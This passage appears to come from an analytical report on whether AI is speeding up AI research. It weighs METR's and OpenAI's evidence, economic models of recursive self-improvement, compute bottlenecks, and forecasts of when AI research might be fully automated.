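Effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one requires three from efficiency. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, progress depends on the square root of each, so labor alone has to increase four- to ninefold. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is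 about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

Faster execution alone could produce a tenfold increase, even if people still had all the ideas. Anthropic's essay treats setting the direction as less than 10% of the work. Suppose people spend five days of a 100-day project on this and can't do it any faster. If AI makes the other 95 days of work 19 times as fast, that work takes five days, and the whole project takes ten.

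### Other explanations for Anthropic's speedup

AI may have had less to do with the acceleration than METR believes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they were still poor. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up only once, in late 2025, so the company may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

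This would explain why the speedup looks smaller when METR includes other developers. It could also explain why OpenAI's models kept improving at their new, faster rate after 2024. METR credits AI with most of the continued pace at Anthropic, but its reasons are redacted.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a rate of progress 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. A jump alone doesn't fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could defend that account using only public models, but not after adding the unreleased ones. dprkay accepts that progress is now about twice as fast but suspects that the rate was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted named hiring as a leading cause,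 and another favored a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic's research has probably improved in some way, because its models are getting better at a faster rate while its training compute is not growing any faster. AI has likely contributed, given how much of the work it now does. But the 80% figure depends on METR's judgment of evidence the public can't see.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

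In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same held-out text from its own code. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token now rises by about 17% a year, up from about 2%.

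Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss excludes the effects of reinforcement learning. The late arrival of reasoning models therefore can't explain this break, though it might explain Anthropic's. But loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

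Broader capability indexes show no matching break. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Such differences might keep an improvement in pretraining from showing up in the benchmarks, but this is only a hypothesis.

One possible cause of the break is AI itself. OpenAI's researchers delegated more work to it and ran more experiments in 2026, and faster research should lead to better training methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining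 problems and then did several larger training runs in quick succession, using methods it had developed in the meantime and compute it could have used earlier. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default unless another explanation proves better, and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out.

A backlog could easily produce a break this large. If two and a half years' worth of normal progress reaches the models within six months, progress looks five times as fast as usual. The measured ratio would be even higher, because the two stalled years would also have lowered the earlier trend.

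The timing favors gw's explanation for the start of the break. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the developers of a model finished in February or March had probably chosen its main methods by late 2025. OpenAI's median researcher still made only modest use of agents then, and agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked until June. AI could have contributed much more to the later models, which also help determine the steeper trend. If a backlog caused the break, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, whereas the fast decline is more likely to last if AI-driven research caused it. There is less than a year of data, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

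Even a lasting acceleration wouldn't show whether people or machines had the ideas, because more compute, cleaner data or a better architecture lowers loss no matter who thought of the change. OpenAI's test text is code, so training on a larger share of code would probably lower the loss too.

### Whether the machines are making discoveries

According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded from interviews at Anthropic that AI could not yet make major advances on its own in the parts of model training that matter most, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. An employee quoted in Anthropic's essay similarly said that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

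The published evidence therefore mostly shows AI speeding up the execution of human ideas. It also suggests that Anthropic has plenty of ideas. Its employees now come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue, and Claude writes code faster than they can review it. The ability to tell which projects matter and which results to trust is still scarce.

However, these measurements could easily miss a discovery made by an AI. An agent might develop a new architecture with a few hundred lines of code and a handful of experiments, which would hardly change a company's totals for either. A capability index would reflect the improvement without showing where it came from. METR's interviews could have uncovered such a case, though a laboratory would have strong commercial reasons to redact it.

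Anthropic's essay, which Clark co-wrote, repeats his case that AI research is mostly execution, and argues that Claude may not need to make original discoveries for progress to keep accelerating. The company also suspects that models will acquire research taste, as they eventually learned to explain jokes. It concedes that good judgment might not come from more compute and data, in which case the field would need a new idea, such as a successor to the transformer. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving. But its only published measure of judgment about the next step in research uses another Claude model as the judge.

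## Could AI research speed itself up if machines cannot make the conceptual discoveries?

Anthropic's argument that progress could keep accelerating without original discovery relies on a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more of the research, which produces better systems. The statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, AI-made software improvements keep progress accelerating without more hardware. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss why this would be faster and harder to govern than an explosion that had to wait for new chips and factories.

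In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues respond to Good that even if machines can do all the research, progress may slow down because improvements get harder to find or some other input runs short. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how strongly AI improvements feed back into further improvements.

### The feedback condition

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Let R stand for research effort, which combines human researchers, AI agents and the compute for experiments. Leaving out a constant, economists often model progress as:

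growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. The ratio r = λ/β gives the returns to research effort.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R doubles too. But the next doubling of A is harder, and achieving it in the same time requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 2, that factor is about 1.4, so a doubled R is more than enough and progress speeds up. If r is 2/3, the factor is about 2.8, and progress slows down. An explosion therefore requires r to be greater than 1, so that each doubling of software quality increases research by more than the next doubling requires.

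Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. With r at 2, the next doublings take 4.2 months and then 3. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months, though a real system would reach some physical limit first. With r at 2/3, the next doublings take 8.5 months and then 12. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also describes possibly hyperbolic growth above the threshold and a gradual slowdown below it.

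Researchers can estimate r from past data. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the extra research effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at the threshold of 1.

That threshold applies if twice the efficiency means twice the research effort. While AI does only part of the work, the condition has two more terms:

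r × (how much research effort rises with AI capability) × (how much capability rises with efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last term at about 6.5. The loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive. The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which comes to about 9% a point when spread over the 16 points the company's models had gained since coding agents arrived. Even that is probably too high, though Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing.

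The result is sensitive to its inputs. Epoch AI warned that some analyses of a software intelligence explosion had used overly conservative estimates of software progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, Epoch's central estimate, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

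Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that leading philosophical defenses of rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions that lack enough support. Economists now have data on some of these assumptions, but the data don't settle which side of the threshold AI research is on.

They also come from a period when people supplied both the ideas and the execution. Tripling the number of researchers tripled the number who might invent a transformer as well as the number who could debug one. If AI systems add only execution, the value of r from that period may be too high for them. The size of the error depends on whether waiting for discoveries only delays each project or whether the discoveries determine how much work there is for the machines to do. The numbers in the next two cases are illustrations, not estimates.

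### If projects have to wait for people

Suppose a fixed share h of the time in each project goes into steps that only people can do, and AI makes everything else s times faster. The project then becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. If h is 5% and s is 100, the speedup is 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17. If h is 20% and s is still 100, the speedup is about 5.

Faster machines can't raise these figures much. With the human share at 5%, making the machines another ten times faster raises the overall speedup from 17 to just under 20, where 20 is the limit. Moving researchers to the human steps full time leads to the same limit, because someone who used to spend 5% of the week on those steps can then handle 20 times as many projects.

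In this case the feedback loop weakens as machines improve, because each improvement adds less to research effort than the one before. Progress becomes much faster but doesn't keep accelerating unless the human share of the work shrinks as well. Even so, 17 times the old pace would be a drastic change. Anthropic's figure of less than 10% for setting the direction would put the limit above 10 times the old pace.

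### If ideas are the fuel

The first case assumes that useful work never runs out once a person has made the necessary decision. But a conceptual discovery may make only a limited number of improvements possible. The transformer gave researchers years of work on optimizers, data and training settings, and that work may eventually run out.

Suppose people have one major idea every five years, and each idea allows exactly five years of engineering progress at human speed. Agents that work 100 times as fast would finish that engineering in about 18 days, then have nothing useful to do until somebody has the next idea. The table compares this case with the bottleneck case, counting progress in years at the old pace and starting when a new idea has just arrived.

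| Time since automation | Old pace | People needed for 20% of project time | Ideas as fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1 year | 1 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 4 years | 4 | 19 | 5 |
| 9 years | 9 | 43 | 10 |

For about a year, the initial burst looks more impressive than the bottleneck case. Progress then returns, on average, to the pace at which people produce new ideas. A backlog of unfinished work from earlier ideas would make the burst larger but would not change the pace afterward.

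Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways such a "growth spurt" could end. First, AI might improve only some of the parts that determine overall efficiency. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI cuts the compute needed for the second by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the run is only about twice as efficient, and further work on the second process would save almost no more compute. Second, improvements might reach a natural ceiling. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at best become twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as it does for running finished models more efficiently, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test.

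The illustration is probably too pessimistic because it keeps the pace of human ideas fixed. People who no longer have to debug code have more time to think, and they can find out within a day whether a strange idea works. Unexpected experimental results can also suggest ideas. But people might have fewer ideas once machines do the coding, if Owen's interviewee was right that writing code helps researchers understand a new problem.

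### Telling the two cases apart

A burst of fast progress could happen in either case, so the acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't show which case applies. What happens inside the projects is more informative.

If progress is limited by how many people can interpret results, finished experiments will pile up, and a laboratory can speed things up by hiring more people with good judgment. If improvements instead gradually use up the existing ideas, nothing has to wait, but each improvement costs more than the last. The cost should drop sharply when somebody introduces a new kind of method. A laboratory could look for this pattern by recording how much it spends on agents and experiments for each 1% gain in efficiency, and when each new method arrives.

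There is some evidence for each. Anthropic's backlog of projects and unreviewed code is what one would expect if people were the bottleneck. A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe gives some support to the fuel case. In it, an agent tried to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun. Human contributors' labor cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agent's first improvements cost less, but its returns fell much faster than people's, and it largely stopped finding improvements after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agent to someone picking apples who quickly takes the ones within reach.

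METR's curve for the agent comes from a single run, and newer models may do better. In Prime Intellect's August test on another track of the competition, Claude Fable 5 closed most of the gap to the human record with methods that resembled published ones, so more progress was possible from existing ideas than the METR run suggests. Neither experiment shows how much progress existing ideas would allow on the biggest models.

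### When experiments need more chips

Execution includes running experiments, and a faster programmer can't make a chip train a model any sooner. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) explains that this limit stalls progress only if research labor and compute are "gross complements", meaning that a large supply of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. In that case, adding more AI researchers doesn't help. If the two are substitutes, more thought can replace many experiments. Whitfill and Wu think it is far from obvious that they are complements. They tried to test this using changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

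If machines cannot make the conceptual discoveries, research labor and experiments might behave more like complements. A system that only executes has to run all the tests, while a researcher with a good theory of why a method works may be able to skip most of them.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about what would happen if labor suddenly became abundant. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has the employee's skills but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much cognitive labor. Its compute keeps growing at the usual rate, apart from the extra chips needed to run the copies.

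Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queued for chips, so more labor would not speed up progress enormously. Overall, the five thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. The table shows each answer, with the implied speedup in parentheses.

| Researcher | Shorter period | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years (1.5×) | 30 years in 10 years (3×) |
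| 2 | 5 years in 18 months (3.3×) | No estimate |
| 3 | No estimate | 60 years in 3 years (20×) |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months (10×) | 10 years in 3–4 years (2.5–3.3×) |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year (3×) | 10 years in 1–2 years (5–10×) |

Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress followed by a slower pace, as in the fuel case, while researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow. One participant thought that once the company had used up the readily available improvements, further ones would yield less and less without more compute. Another expected a paradigm shift comparable to the transformer within three to ten years and thought that abundant labor would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

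The researchers also disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. Researcher 5 thought eliminating all bugs would cut the time experiments take by about 5%, while researchers 3 and 4 thought it would make experiments go two to five times faster. "Bug" included a well-coded experiment that answers a misguided question, so part of this gain would come from better research taste. Estimates of the speedup from doing more tests on small models ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small tests might reject some good methods, however. One researcher gave the example of training with human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but might not improve GPT-2.

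These answers are informed guesses from March 2024, before coding agents were useful. Forethought chose the participants from its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The scenario also gives the copies all the skills of their human originals, including any ability to make conceptual discoveries. If machines lacked that ability, the speedup would presumably be smaller. Compute also keeps growing in the scenario, so the answers concern AI progress as a whole rather than an explosion through software alone.

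*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that experiments are needed to provide better evidence because experts disagree so widely. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers or agents and others more compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

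### Gains that need larger training runs

A software intelligence explosion has to happen on roughly fixed hardware, but developers made most of their past software progress while their training runs were growing. The difference matters because the transformer and some other methods produce larger gains as training compute grows.

In the usual model, capability C is the product of efficiency A and training compute T, so C = A × T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better software helps only if there is enough compute to exploit it. Suppose A and T are both 100, which makes C 10,000 in either model. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability rises tenfold in the usual model but stays at 10,000 in the alternative until T also rises. Under the alternative, an explosion on fixed hardware would therefore stall almost immediately,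 no matter how much the algorithms improved.

Real methods fall between these extremes. Forethought used the first version of the MIT analysis to estimate how much the distinction matters. If training budgets grow as they did between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubles about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it doubles about every 13 months, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the switch to the transformer, without which doubling would take much longer.

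In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson accepted that this makes estimates of r too high but argued that the error is probably small. The size of the error depends on how companies measure progress. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 operations and better algorithms in 2026. The old algorithms would need 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold.

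A fair test for an explosion would instead train the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations, as if the company had bought no new chips. If the old algorithms would need 2.5×10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks that companies make such comparisons every few months, when compute has grown less, so the correction would be even smaller.

Davidson's correction is much smaller than Forethought's because their starting points differ. The MIT analysis counts the transformer's growing lead over older networks as new progress, but a company comparing this year's transformer with last year's does not.

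His reply therefore works well for estimates of r based on companies' recent internal figures, if the companies measure progress as he guesses, but less well for estimates that cover many years. Cunningham and colleagues took their threefold annual growth from the study by Ho and colleagues, whose data go back to 2012. If the true growth rate at fixed compute is half that, r falls from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold for a self-sustaining loop doubles to about 30% a point. Even a small correction matters when r is close to 1. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, the correction lowers the growth rate by about 24%, enough to take an r of 1.3 just below 1. He wants companies to publish the data that would replace those numbers.

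Even if researchers measure more often, growing compute still helps them notice methods whose advantage grows with scale, because that advantage is easier to see in large runs. Automated researchers with a fixed compute budget would have to recognize these methods while the advantage was still small.

The opposite conclusion is also possible. Commenters under a summary by MIT FutureTech disagreed about the implications of two changes accounting for most of the measured progress. One thought this made an explosion through software alone unlikely, or at least slow. Another replied that nobody knows what a third such change would do. Forethought similarly suggests in its notes that an explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 operations might yield many methods that are out of reach at 10^27.

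The optimistic reading is less helpful if machines can't make conceptual discoveries, because a third change on the scale of the transformer would probably be one. Automated researchers on fixed hardware might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement may still be feasible this way. But it would mean moving away from the methods that produced most past gains, which would probably take more new ideas than continuing to scale up.

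### Which versions need machine discovery

AI research can become many times faster even if machines make no conceptual discoveries. People can supply the concepts while AI systems do the rest, and the speedup then depends on how much human work remains and how many experiments the available chips can run. A burst of progress could also come from existing ideas.

Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to achieve. Tuning and recombination alone could produce it if they kept r high enough, and it would then continue until the stock of improvements ran low. It might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that agents would rapidly get better at raising benchmark scores and optimizing algorithms while remaining worse at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. The agents' research would then accelerate, but most other abilities and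 the wider economy would not keep up.

An intelligence explosion that continues after existing ideas run out needs new concepts at an accelerating rate. People could not supply them for long, since the number of human researchers can't double every few months. But machines don't need to be able to make discoveries at the start. They could gain that ability along the way if improvements from known methods are enough to produce a system that has it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is optimizing only for a benchmark score and finds a much more efficient learning algorithm, which then improves many other abilities. If machines do gain the ability along the way, their initial lack of it would delay the explosion or split it into two stages. If the improvements run out first, progress slows to the pace of human ideas.

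AI progress depends less on discovery when the acceleration includes hardware. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, and larger training runs get more out of existing methods. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can in principle sustain itself without better algorithms, if gains in capability raise income enough. They expect it to be slower than the software loop, and it could stall if the economy can't grow fast enough to pay for the next generation of chips and power plants.

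## What do forecasts of automated AI research assume about discovery?

Several forecasters have estimated dates for the automation of AI research or for the intelligence explosion that might follow. Their estimates are hard to compare because they refer to different events, some of which don't require machines to discover anything new.

Two of the forecasts, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion from November 27. Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil co-wrote the 2022 study of algorithmic progress in computer vision and now works at Google DeepMind. Two weeks before the discussion, Kokotajlo's group revised its dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher"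 will arrive. The group defines that arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI systems as researchers than only the best humans.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI is as good as the best people at AI research | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months |
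| Patel | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A Superhuman AI Researcher exists | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| OpenAI | The company has a "true automated AI researcher" | Goal for March 2028 |

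### How much discovery each event needs

Of these forecasts, Clark's requires the least original discovery. The system only has to be capable of building a successor, and Clark expects the first demonstration to involve a model well behind the frontier. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark said the successor should be better than the original. A system could achieve this by training a larger model with known methods. Clark gives the event a 30% chance of happening by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

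Clark thinks models may become creative enough to find new research paths if scaling continues, but the forecast doesn't depend on their doing so. He sees a weak sign against machine creativity. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which became famous for its originality. Ten years later, Clark wrote, no more impressive example of machine insight had replaced it.

Patel's first event sets a higher standard, because it requires AI to match the best human researchers, who occasionally invent something like the transformer. Patel expects AI to reach this level mainly by solving well-defined problems. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would soon match experts in every other field.

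OpenAI's date is a target and implies no particular probability. It comes from an October 2025 announcement cited in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The phrase "automated AI researcher" could describe a system that chooses its own problems or one that solves problems people assign. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met an earlier goal, an automated research intern.

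Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about how much AI progress will speed up further progress. Erdil sees a 10–20% chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years that packs perhaps ten years of progress into six months, because he doesn't think the evidence justifies a higher estimate. His median date for full automation is 2040, so he expects a much slower path if the explosion doesn't come early. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects remaining weaknesses, such as how much data models need, to disappear soon afterward as progress accelerates. In his account, automation doesn't require the hardest discoveries, which come afterward.

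The AI Futures Project has quickly moved its forecasts earlier. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher was 2031, and by August 2026 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November revision followed METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

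This is good evidence that their model underestimated how much AI would speed up research, but only indirect evidence about discovery, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Lifland and colleagues also extended several simple trends, including reported gains in researchers' productivity and the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation, and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. None of the trends distinguishes a system that invents methods from one that is very good at applying them.

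Others are more cautious. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in September that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence that full automation was imminent. After reading METR's later report, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

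### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's forecasts rely partly on a computer model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an "Automated Coder", which the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with the best human researcher's. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human help.

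Better coding matters less as the stages go on, because experiments have to wait for chips. Speed then depends mostly on research taste, which in this model includes setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The model reduces all of this to one number, the value a researcher gets from each experiment:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how much experimental work the available coders and chips can do. Research effort raises software efficiency according to the growth equation behind the feedback condition. Here λ equals 1, and β again measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. A median human researcher has a taste of 1. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation of taste therefore multiplies the value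 of an experiment by about 1.5. AI systems gain a fixed number of these standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor.

A taste-only singularity occurs if, after full automation, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. This is the same feedback condition as before, but with better-chosen experiments instead of more researchers. Suppose β is 0.6, so that doubling software efficiency makes the next doubling about 1.5 times as hard. The next doubling then takes slightly less time than the last if the better AI gets 1.6 times as much from each experiment, but about 15% longer if it gets only 1.3 times as much.

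With the parameters Eli Lifland chose in December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the median case, and 38% of simulations had a taste-only singularity. In the model, an explosion could still fizzle out, or continue only because the company was adding chips.

These equations have no separate term for conceptual discovery. They imply that a system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much from each experiment, unless it reached the model's upper limits on taste first. Nobody knows whether such a system would find new architectures 45 times as often or would only choose extremely well among existing ones. If it would only choose well, and known methods run out, the model will overestimate progress in the last stage.

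### What *TasteVal*'s trend would change

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how fast AI's research taste was improving. *TasteVal* provides a measurement by testing models' experimental taste on fixed problems. In its results, the models' compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index since December 2025, whereas Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points.

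They then put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, kept Kokotajlo's other parameters, and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With *TasteVal*'s trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Superintelligence here means an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, has a lead over the best humans at least twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

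*TasteVal* calls the substitution naive and says that the results aren't forecasts. The substitution assumes that the recent trend will continue, and that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on tasks with quick, reliable scores and a single chip. It also assumes that the abilities *TasteVal* doesn't test, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the ones it tests. This last assumption matters most for discovery. None of the submissions counted as Invented, and *TasteVal* warns that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. If the untested abilities improve more slowly, the higher figures are upper bounds.

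The trend is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original value. Before December 2025, the multiplier took 15.7 points to double, so using the older trend would have made a singularity less likely. The calculation is most useful for showing how strongly the model's dates depend on one poorly known number.

The AI Futures Project had already seen some of this evidence. In its August update, it reported that early *TasteVal* results had led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly taste improves. Kokotajlo left his unchanged because it was already higher.

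*TasteVal* also applied its trend to the equations of Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, algorithmic progress sustains itself over most of the range they consider plausible. If a third of research spending goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments account for more than about 30% of spending. A continuing need for human ideas could therefore prevent the explosion even if experimental taste kept improving at the measured rate.

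### Does full automation need a new paradigm?

Some researchers think current methods won't reach full automation. They include Sutton, who is developing new learning algorithms, and some of the academics Field and colleagues interviewed.

One plausible obstacle is the lack of continual learning. Toner and colleagues point out that AI systems work from their training data and what they are given for a task, and don't accumulate skills throughout their lives as people do. This could seriously handicap them in research, because months of failed experiments teach a researcher things nobody has written down.

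Kokotajlo is generally unimpressed by arguments about the limits of current methods, but in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* he takes seriously the concern that they lack continual learning and data efficiency. He replies that automating research may not require either. A company could pool what all its deployed agents learn, let them manage enormous files of notes, and update the model's weights regularly. He also expects the paradigm shifts that supply the missing abilities to follow soon after automation has greatly accelerated research.

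The second reply depends on the first. If a system needs continual learning to take over research, people will have to discover how to provide it, though AI can run their experiments. Suppose that discovery would take ten years at the old pace. Making research five times as fast would cut this to two years if the delay comes from testing ideas, but might barely help if nobody has yet thought of the right one.

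Past progress in AI gives the optimists some support. In 2025, a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked the AI Futures team about the need for a paradigm shift. The team replied that claims of fundamental limits had repeatedly failed, most obviously when reasoning models appeared, but acknowledged that there were still good objections about the speed and unevenness of progress. Because people developed reasoning models, this record is better evidence that such limits can be overcome than that machines can find out how to overcome them.

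### Observations that could separate the views

CSET held a workshop in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how the automation of AI research would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four of these ideas.

| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI multiplies productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000, and soon overcomes each bottleneck |
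| Fizzle | Automation continues, but research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early |
| Amdahl's law | AI automates coding and experiments but not, for example, new research programs, which then limit the overall pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do |

The last two leave the most room for human discovery. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of both from Sayash Kapoor, who also took part in the shadow evaluations.

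Evidence may not settle the disagreement in advance, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. When AI fails at a seemingly simple task, such as using a mouse and keyboard, people who expect fast progress can blame the software tools around the model. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. On this view, automating such tasks faster would only bring the field to its next obstacle sooner.

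Some observations would still favor one picture over another. The expanding pie would gain support if researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work after handing over the old ones. A company that laid off junior engineers while hiring more research scientists would probably be expecting AI to automate execution before ideas. Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, and the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. That fraction comes closest to measuring discovery, if someone also records whether each improvement was a new method or a well-tuned old one.

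Toner and colleagues also propose measuring how quickly AI advances through four levels of work, which from lowest to highest are engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for ideation or for strategy and leadership. *TasteVal* now covers part of ideation, but setting a research agenda remains much harder to test. They warn that there may be little data on the highest level until shortly before full automation.

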